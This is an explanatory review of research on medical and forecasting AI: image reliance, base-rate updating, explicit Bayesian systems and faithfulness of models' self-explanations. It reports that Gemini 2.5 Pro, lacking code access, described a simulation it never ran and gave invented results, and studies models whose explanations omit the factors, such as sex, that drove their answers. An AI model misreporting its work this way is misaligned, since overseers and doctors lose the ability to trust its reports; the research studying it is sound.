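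To test whether answers depended on the finding itself, the researchers blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing it. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models in the "uses image" category. Blacking out a rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 3% to 10%. The RAD-DINO classifier had the highest premium, but hiding the marked region changed only 6% of its correct answers, so it must often have relied on something elsewhere in the X-ray. That need not be a fault, because when two radiologists did a version of the same test, hiding the region changed 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's.

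High confidence in an answer did not indicate that it depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 94% for those that didn't. The other image-using systems showed the same pattern. This may be partly because an answer at 99.7% confidence can lose 20 decibans of support and remain at 77%, a loss that counting changed answers would miss.

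Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *When Evidence Vanishes* by measuring the loss of support directly. They subtract the log-probability of the strongest wrong answer from that of the correct one, and record how far the difference falls when they mask the relevant region. They then subtract the fall caused by masking a random region of the same size. Two small models trained on retinal images differed in accuracy by only 0.11 points, but scored 0.79 and 2.02 on this measure. For a question with two options, these scores equal 3.4 and 8.8 decibans.

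The eight systems in the audit all have publicly available weights, but swapping evidence needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that fitted a previously wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that models rely on superficial associations between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the images would have repeated its original answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 must often have followed the new image. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

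### Cases where the usual answer is wrong

Images of rare anatomy provide a natural version of the swap test. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 such images, including hands with six fingers and kidneys fused into one, and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy. They asked 25 models simple questions, such as how many kidneys the image showed. Mean accuracy was 71% on the ordinary images and 28% on the rare ones, compared with 91% and 83% for three medical students.

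Most of the errors were answers that would be correct for typical anatomy. When the patient had a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" 96% of the time, and when a hand had extra fingers, they answered "five" 74% of the time. Warning the models that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy on the rare images by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it in the other. Larger models in the same family did no better. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have improved.

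The models may have ignored the images, but a strong prior combined with poor image recognition would produce the same errors. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most familiar kind of fused kidney, so the prior log-odds are about −27 decibans. A model that extracts 20 decibans of evidence from the image should still answer "two". The students' scores show that the images contain enough evidence to overcome the prior, but the models may have failed to extract it, or extracted it and given it too little weight. Mayer and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these explanations.

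One of their follow-up tests does suggest that the prior causes the gap. When the prompt falsely led the models to expect unusual anatomy, the gap reversed, and they did worse on the ordinary images. A sentence in the prompt had apparently replaced the learned prior and outweighed the image in the same way. In a small exploratory test, the researchers asked about treatment decisions instead of anatomy, and models tended to choose the cautious option whatever the image showed. A model may therefore lean towards "normal" on one question and "abnormal" on another.

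### Checking a single answer

The premium of 22.7 points summarizes 1,150 answers. A doctor deciding about a single answer would find it more useful to be warned if that answer did not use the image, and researchers have proposed several ways to produce such warnings.

The simplest is to run the model again without the image and compare. *To See or To Please* (2026) defines a score for this, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities with the image differ from its probabilities without it. If Patient A's model gives 69% with the scan and 20% without, the score is

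0.69 × log₂(0.69/0.20) + 0.31 × log₂(0.31/0.80) = 0.81 bits

This is the average of the two pointwise V-information scores from the earlier example (+1.8 bits if A is ill and −1.4 if not), weighted by the model's own probabilities. A doctor could therefore calculate it before knowing the diagnosis. A score near zero means the image made no difference to the output.

But a low score does not always mean that the model failed to use the image. If a model rates most X-rays as likely to be normal before seeing them, and then correctly reads a normal one, its answer will barely change. A warning based on the score would therefore flag many readings of healthy patients that did use the image. The comparison also has the same problems as other tests that remove the image.

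In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs that the models were answering without using the image, even when they had it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate two kinds of answer. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. To stop the probes from relying on topic or wording, the researchers paired lightly reworded versions of the same question whose answers had received different labels.

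Simple linear probes trained on these pairs were right 57% to 81% of the time (chance was 50%), depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network. This is good evidence that the activations contain some relevant information, but the probes are too inaccurate to use for warnings in a clinic. Probes that read the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% on one set of radiology questions. But they need a second run without the image, and anyone who has done that run can compare the two answers directly, which is how the researchers made the labels.

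The labels also have the same weakness as the score, since a model can give the same answer twice even if it read the image properly the first time. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are a rule of thumb and that their evidence is correlational. Nobody has yet shown that changing the activations the probes detect would make a model rely on the image. For now, the probes are promising for research but shouldn't be used to issue warnings about individual cases.

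A more modest check is whether the image fits the question at all. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a detector that compares the question with each part of the image before the model's answer reaches the user. With an ordinary prompt, the 14 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered at least 76% of questions whose image was blank or unrelated. The detector alone let through about 10% of these questions. It would catch a failed upload, but it doesn't show whether the model used an image that does fit. Images of the right kind from the wrong case are the hardest to catch, and Ahmed and colleagues found the same with models they had trained to decline questions with mismatched images.

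A hospital could also use swaps to check a single case, by running Patient A's question with the scans of 20 past patients who turned out not to have the disease. If the model still gives about 69% for most of them, A's scan probably contributed little. One swap would not be enough, since Qwen3-VL-32B changed a quarter of its correct answers even when the new X-ray had the same label. The hospital would need past scans with reliable diagnoses and 20 extra runs per answer checked.

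## Tests of whether language models combine base rates and evidence correctly

Swapping Patient A's scan can show that a model's answer depends on the scan, but not that the answer changes by the right amount. To check the amount, researchers need problems whose correct answer they know. Some problems state the base rate and the strength of the evidence, so the model only has to combine them. Others require the model to supply the base rate itself, as it must when a doctor describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis. Recent models combine stated figures almost perfectly if they can reason before answering. The evidence on whether they supply good figures themselves is older and less encouraging.

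### When the problem states the base rate

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who bought a bet on each outcome at those prices, with each bet paying $1 if it won, would spend $1.23 and get back $1 whatever happened. Philosophers call bets like these, which guarantee a loss, a Dutch book.

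The researchers looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios. Some paired an event with its negation, some described one event in two ways, and others asked about increasingly demanding thresholds. When each question had its own conversation, the three models contradicted themselves more than half the time in nearly every test. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one. Models seem able to keep their probabilities consistent when those probabilities appear in the same conversation, but they don't seem to carry a fixed set from one conversation to the next. A doctor who asks for a base rate in one conversation and a diagnosis in another may therefore get inconsistent figures.

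Filbry and colleagues built *ProteinWorld* to test how models update probabilities. It is a set of invented worlds in which a model has to identify a protein. The names are made up, so knowledge from training doesn't help. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the probability of each experimental result for each protein. The model picks an experiment, receives the result, gives new probabilities and repeats.

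In a small example with four equally probable proteins, one measurement practically ruled out all but two, Xylocorein and Nebulase. The measurement was about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so the correct probability of Xylocorein was 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% when it had to answer immediately and 96.7% when it could reason first. The measurement provided 14.6 decibans of evidence for Xylocorein over Nebulase, but the immediate answer reflected only 2.6.

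*ProteinWorld* also has a hard version, in which no simple formula gives the likelihoods and the model has to estimate them by simulation. The table shows one example of each version. The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the model's, calculated for this report from the published probabilities. The divergence is zero for a perfect answer and very large when a model rules out something that is still possible.

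| Model and conditions | Protein | Model's probability | Correct probability | Divergence over all proteins (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, simple version, no reasoning | Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B, simple version, reasoning | Xylocorein | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard version, reasoning | Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 26.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard version, reasoning but told not to simulate | Somatoplexin | 0% | 26.1% | 7.1 |
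| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard version, reasoning and code | Somatoplexin | 26.6% | 26.1% | 0.001 |

(The 7.1 treats a probability of zero as one in a million, as the researchers did, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite.)

The averages over 40 runs show the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models diverged widely from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 points lower than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the average divergence of the three models that support it was close to zero on the simple version, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the end.

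On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation. When it could not run code, it described a simulation it never ran and reported invented results. When it had access to Python, it wrote a correct program with a million samples for each protein. An overseer who read only the description of the method would have found nothing wrong in either case.

Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, a game in which the model guesses an animal from yes-or-no answers. The game has no external table of likelihoods, so the researchers asked the model how probable each answer was for each animal, applied Bayes' rule to those figures, and compared the result with the model's overall judgment. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This is a weaker test than *ProteinWorld* because a model with mistaken beliefs about animals could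 still pass it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and the other models are small, so the leading models of late 2026 probably do at least as well. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on problems closer to Patient A's. Each problem described a test and gave a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. For a test as strong as Patient A's, the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%, respectively.

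Jhang measured how much the log-odds of a model's answer rose for each one-unit rise in the log-odds of the base rate. This slope is 1 if the base rate gets its full weight and 0 if it is ignored. The average answers in Kahneman and Tversky's engineer and lawyer experiment, 50% and 55%, give a slope of about 0.12. The models' slopes were close to 1 and their errors were small. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model answering without reasoning, did well.

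Results were worse when Jhang put the figures into short stories. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was still off by less than half a point on average, but four models without reasoning missed by 11 to 26 points. Some of that error may come from the format, since many questions required answers on an unusual scale, such as 0 to 13. But Qwen3-8B did even worse on the usual 0 to 100 scale. It may have been repeating one number instead of combining several, since 14 of its 32 answers on that scale matched a percentage in the story, such as the base rate or the test's hit rate.

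In a later experiment, four models without built-in reasoning were off by 5.1 points when they answered directly. Asking for the calculation reduced the error to 0.8 points, while asking for five weighted guesses, a technique meant to reduce bias, raised it to 10.5.

Combining the figures is therefore not the weak step for a recent model that can reason before answering. But unlike a patient's file, these problems contain every figure the model needs and have a form that makes it fairly obvious that Bayes' rule applies.

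### When the model has to supply the base rate

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 clinicians had already answered, and ran each case 100 times. In four of the cases, the model had to estimate the probability of a disease before a test, and then after a positive and a negative result. Its median estimate for pneumonia before the test was 72%, compared with the clinicians' median of 80% and a reference range of 25% to 42%.

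With estimates from before and after the test, we can separate errors in the prior from errors in weighing the evidence. The last two columns of the table give rough values for the change in log-odds after a positive result, calculated from GPT-4's medians and the midpoints of the reference ranges.

| Case | Before test: GPT-4 | Before test: reference | After positive: GPT-4 | After positive: reference | Weight implied by GPT-4 (decibans) | Weight implied by reference (decibans) |
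|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | +8.7 | +3.9 |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 0.2–0.3% | 8% | 3–9% | +9.3 | +14.1 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 3% | 1–4% | 69% | 2–11% | +18.6 | +4.3 |

GPT-4's errors differed by condition. For cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), it started from a reasonable figure but gave the test far too much weight. For pneumonia, it started too high and also overweighted the test. For breast cancer, its final answer of 8% was within the reference range, but only because a starting figure about four times too high made up for giving the test too little weight. A doctor who checked only the final answer would have found no problem, and a report of how much came from the base rate and how much from the test would have misled them.

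GPT-4's estimates also depended on how the question described the patient. One case mentioned a urinary tract infection, although the patient had bacteria in the urine without any symptoms. The model's median estimate of the probability of infection was 26% before the test and 90% after a positive result, while the upper limits of the reference ranges were 1% and 8%. Rodman and colleagues think the model accepted the diagnosis in the question, which some clinicians recognized as wrong.

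The fifth case was an abstract problem that supplied the figures. GPT-4's median answer after a positive result was 2%, which was correct, while the clinicians' was 95%. So a model could already do the calculation well in 2023, even though it supplied poor figures for real diseases. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its errors on these cases are now mostly of historical interest. Later clinical tests have used real patients or more cases, but mostly with open models much smaller than the leading ones.

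A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probability a model gives to "yes" could serve as a patient's probability of disease before further tests. They gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked about three conditions. Doctors who reviewed the records had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

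The probability of "yes" was always between 32.3% and 33.7%, so it reflected neither how common each condition was nor anything about the patient. It ranked patients no better than chance, and asking the models to state a percentage worked hardly any better. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions. A 33% from one of these models is a learned prior produced by the question's format, or something close to it, though it would look like a cautious estimate.

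### Changing the prior in a clinical prompt

If a model supplies poor base rates, a hospital could put better ones in the prompt. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, describing the base rates in words rather than numbers. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the written histories and image descriptions from 322 radiology quiz cases and asked for three possible diagnoses. With no context, the list included the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. The figure was 70.2% when the prompt explained that these were quiz cases, which tend to feature rare diseases, and 59.9% when it presented the patients as visitors to a primary care clinic.

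The changes in individual cases make sense. For example, one patient had a glomus tumour of the breast, which is very rare. The model listed it when the prompt gave no context, but in the primary care version it left the tumour out and suggested a more common benign growth first.

A perfect Bayesian would also have done worse with the primary care prompt, because the prompt was false, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the model used the information about the population. However, the model gave no probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether it adjusted by the right amount. The quiz prompt also told the model directly to expect rare diseases, which is more help than a hospital's name or a prevalence figure would give. The share of cases where the model's first choice was correct rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%, which could be due to chance.

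In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had models read intensive-care records and give numerical estimates of the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The main model, Qwen3-8B, performed poorly. Its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%.

The researchers then kept the patient's current data fixed and told the model that the previous estimate of the risk was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Changing the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, on the risk of needing drugs to raise blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

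Whether a 26-point shift is too large or too small depends on what the supplied number means. If it is a base rate and the patient's data are uninformative, the estimate should move by the full 80 points. Even if the data have a likelihood ratio of 9, it should move 49 points, from 50% to 99%. In both cases, the model gave the prior too little weight. But the prompt presented the number as an earlier assessment of the same patient. If the current data already include whatever that assessment relied on, the number adds no information and the estimate should not move at all. Zeng and Zhang are mainly concerned about models relying too much on such numbers, because a model that reads its own earlier answers may repeat old mistakes.

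There is some evidence that language models become less accurate when they can see their own previous estimates. When Qwen3-8B was shown its real previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. In all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy worsened more often than it improved. Instructing the model to look at the evidence first, or warning it about anchoring on the earlier figure, did not fix the problem.

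The model also responded more to unfavorable evidence than to favorable evidence. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. An estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. When Zeng and Zhang corrected for this, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong evidence but not for weak evidence. A comparison in log-odds would have tested more directly whether the model gave the two kinds of evidence equal weight.

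### Group base rates and "Bayesian hypocrisy"

Some base rates are socially sensitive. In 2019, Jack Cao and colleagues found that people use the sex ratio of a profession in their own estimates but criticize others who do the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

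In one test, a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, and one was a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o's median probability that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was about 67%, so both models used sex as a base rate when they had no other evidence. The prompt then included the fact that one of the two had performed surgery, and the models had to give a new estimate. They also had to estimate what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

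In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the posterior is 100% whatever the prior. Claude's answer was always 100% when it had first estimated the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them afterwards. Vitali and Banaji reasonably conclude that the models came close to Bayes' rule. But because such evidence overrides any base rate, the task is a poor test of whether a model weighs base rates properly against evidence.

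In a further experiment, each model first worked through a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. It then judged a person who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, with 4 as neutral. People's median ratings had been 3 to 4. GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1 on every scale. In a related game with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a person who said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who said both were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same to both.

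Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used sex in their own estimates. But the low ratings for accuracy are consistent with the models' other answers. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and X is wrong to think the man more likely to be one. The people in the original study thought that some nurses do perform surgery, so this reasoning doesn't clear them of hypocrisy. It also doesn't explain why Claude gave X the lowest possible rating for fairness in every trial.

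The experiments suggest that a model's stated disapproval of group base rates is no evidence that it avoids using them. A lender who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's sex needs a counterfactual test.

### Systems that compute the posterior openly

Developers can also have ordinary code, instead of the language model, combine the base rate with the evidence. The system uses an explicit prior, the language model helps estimate likelihood ratios, and the code applies Bayes' rule. A doctor can then see both the prior and the likelihood ratios, and a hospital can enter its own base rate.

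Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, built a system like this for diagnosis. The language model turns a patient's replies into structured findings, such as "fever: yes, likely", and phrases the next question. A separate module stores the prior for each disease and the likelihood of each finding. It updates the probabilities, picks the question that should be most informative, and gives or withholds a diagnosis based on a threshold the hospital can set. The language model never receives the current probabilities.

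In tests with simulated patients, cheap language models attached to this module did better than larger ones that handled the whole consultation themselves. The advantage remained when the module's likelihoods came from the same language model it was being compared with. This suggests that the model had the necessary information but used it less well in conversation. In one of the main tests, however, the module's priors and likelihoods came from about a million artificial records produced in the same way as the test cases. A real hospital would not have figures that fitted its patients so well.

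Explicit updating did worse on news events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared explicit updating with a model's own overall judgment on 80 forecasting questions, using the same search results for both. In the explicit version, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10, in two separate calls, how typical each set of results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The code added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then treated the ratio of the adjusted ratings as a likelihood ratio. For example, ratings of 8 and 2 give 8.5/2.5 = 3.4, or 5.3 decibans.

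| Method | Brier index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone (the market price, or 50%) | 63.08 | 0.136 |
| Bayes' rule with estimated likelihoods, best version | 65.73 | 0.117 |
| The model's own overall update | 70.38 | 0.088 |

The explicit method achieved about two-fifths of the improvement that the model's own judgment did. Even this figure overstates the method's performance, because Murphy chose one of its settings using the same 80 questions on which it was tested. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even worse, because the ratios were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

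A system of this kind can fail if the estimated likelihoods already include the prior. Suppose the system asks the language model how strongly Patient A's test result points to the disease. If the model factors in the disease's rarity, it might answer 2.25, A's posterior odds, instead of the likelihood ratio of 9. The code then multiplies 2.25 by the prior odds of 0.25 and gets odds of 0.56, or a probability of 36% instead of 69%. This counts the disease's rarity twice, as Thorn's formula for overlapping reference classes did.

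Murphy guarded against this by deleting the running probability from the notes the model read before rating the evidence. That removes the stated prior but not the learned one, so a model might still give low ratings to evidence for an event it considers unlikely. A developer could test for some of this leakage by changing the stated prior and checking whether the estimated likelihood ratio stays the same. Asking each question in a separate call also helps keep the prior out, but Filbry and colleagues found that models' probabilities tend to contradict one another across separate conversations.

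The other danger is correlation neglect, the error that turned Patient A's 69% into 86%. If five news articles all repeat one press release, adding their weights counts that press release five times. *MoBayes* has the same weakness because it assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known.

Murphy's remedy, called tempering, was to multiply the total weight of evidence by a number below 1. The best version used 0.35, which removed about two-thirds of the estimated weight. In one version that showed the model the full search history, the best setting was zero, which ignores the estimated likelihoods entirely.

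Tempering can correct the total weight of the evidence without correcting the weight of each piece. Multiplying the weights of Patient A's two tests by 0.69 would bring the answer back to 69%. But a patient who had only the scan would then get 39% instead of the correct 50%, because that patient's evidence had no overlap to remove. A model that reads all the evidence together can sometimes recognize repetition. When Zeng and Zhang added redundant information to a patient's record, 97% of the estimates did not change. This may partly explain why the model's own judgment did better than the explicit calculation in Murphy's test.

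Explicit updating seems to work best when the possible diagnoses and findings form a fixed list and someone can count how often they occur together. It helps less when a language model has to invent a likelihood for a page of news. Its advantage may also be shrinking. Filbry and colleagues tested a system for 20 Questions that has the language model judge only one animal and one question at a time and does the rest in code. Recent reasoning models did about as well without the system.

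However, such a system actually computes its output from the stated prior and weights, so a doctor can check or replace either part. A hospital might reasonably accept somewhat worse forecasts in exchange, but a gap as large as the one in Murphy's test would be hard to justify for a serious diagnosis.

A simpler approach is to ask an ordinary model to write down a prior, then the shift due to the evidence, and then its final estimate. Jhang tried this on the story problems. The reasoning model was almost perfect with or without the extra lines. Among the models that didn't reason, Nemotron 3.5's average error fell from 24 points to 17, but Gemma 4 26B's rose from 11 to 15 and GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25. A model prompted this way can give a final estimate that doesn't follow from its stated prior and shift, which the code in *MoBayes* prevents.

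## Tests of whether a model's own account of its reasons is accurate

A model's stated prior and shift may not be what produced its final estimate, even when they add up to it. Suppose a model gives 69% for Patient A and reports relying mainly on the test result. To check this, the doctor has to find out what the estimate actually depended on. Researchers have run many tests that compare models' accounts of their reasons with what changed their answers. The accounts are informative on average, but any single one may well be wrong.

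### Reported weights

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model weighs the facts of a case, so there is usually nothing to check its account against. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training two models to use weights that the researchers had picked at random. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make; Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each character had five weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

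The models next made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models had learned, which closely matched the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

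Common sense about what buyers like can't explain this result, because the weights were random. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the weights, those models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

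Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with new characters and new kinds of choice, where the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation there rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation researchers have found for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

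These correlations are strong evidence that models know something about themselves, but they give less assurance about any single reported weight. Suppose a model reports a weight of +60 for ceiling height. The table shows roughly what a reader can infer about the actual weight, assuming reported and actual weights have the same spread and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Best guess at the actual weight | Range that contains it about two times in three | Chance that the model ranks two attributes correctly |
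|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (GPT-4o before training on reports) | +32 | −16 to +81 | 68% |
| 0.75 (GPT-4o-mini after training on reports) | +45 | +7 to +83 | 77% |
| 0.80 (best result for people) | +48 | +13 to +83 | 80% |

At 0.54, the reader can't even be confident that the model prefers high ceilings. A single report is probably less accurate, because each reported weight in the experiment was an average of up to ten answers.

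A correlation also doesn't measure scale. If a model reported every weight at half its true size, the reported and true weights would still have a correlation of 1. So even a high correlation would not show that a model is right when it attributes half of its answer to the test result.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found that a model can make good decisions while describing them badly. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though the training included no reports. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the large one but never became good at reporting. For the 4-billion and 8-billion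 models, the correlation between reports and choices was negative, meaning they tended to report the opposite of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

A correct report could still be a coincidence, so Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs that the same parts of a model produced both its choices and its reports. They compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones. On a scale where 1 means that exactly the same parts mattered for both tasks, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a hospital can't yet use this method to decide whether to believe its own model. A low score also doesn't prove that a report is wrong, because a model might produce a correct report using different parts from those that produced its choices.

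Models also misreport preferences that nobody instilled on purpose. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two options with four attributes each. In one version, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to them. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, and the researchers used it to infer which attribute had been decisive.

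The attribute a model named matched the inferred one 61% of the time. Some mismatches were near-ties. The two accounts disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, compared with 11% in the quarter where those attributes were furthest apart.

The statistical model could have been wrong, so Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and deleted each attribute in turn. Deleting the attribute the statistical model had inferred changed the AI model's choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the one the AI model had named changed it in 36%. Inferring what mattered from the AI model's choices was therefore more accurate than relying on its own account. The AI models were not naming attributes at random, though, since they almost never named an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when it was included.

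### What explanations leave out

Models usually explain themselves in sentences instead of weights. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a way to test such explanations:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or vital signs.
2. It rewrites the question several times, removing or changing one concept each time.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
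4. The researchers calculate each concept's causal effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when that concept changes (measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence).
5. They also calculate its explanation-implied effect, which is the share of explanations that present the concept as influential.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question.

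In one example of what the method is meant to detect, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

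Matton and colleagues applied the full method to 30 medical exam questions that described a patient. The faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions. The 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59, and the three intervals overlap too much to rank the models. All three models are well behind current ones.

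One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was alert and oriented when she reached the hospital, but insisted she was fat and refused fluids and meals. The table shows three of the concepts for Claude.

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
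| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental status affected the recommendation more than any other concept in the question, but Claude never mentioned it. A doctor who wanted to check the facts behind the recommendation would have started with her blood pressure and pulse, which made little difference.

The method checks whether an explanation cites a concept, not how much importance the explanation gives it, so a model that correctly called the vital signs a minor factor might still score lower. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the second model sometimes makes mistakes and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If two findings point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may not change the answer, even though the model used both.

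### Whether explanations help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend models' explanations. They object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts interact, and that the rewritten cases can be medically inconsistent. Their own test assumes that if a model's explanation describes how it decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases.

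In their experiment, a model answers a question about a real record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will answer for another real record that differs in at most two features. They make the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

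If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes questions and 6% for moral dilemmas.

Some models answer the same question differently on different occasions, so not all of the remaining error is due to their explanations. Predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have produced a gain of only 78%, compared with 36% from the model's actual explanations.

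Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

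Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most for the task. This difficulty, rather than hidden bias, seems to have caused most of the misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more likely if they differed in race, sex or age.

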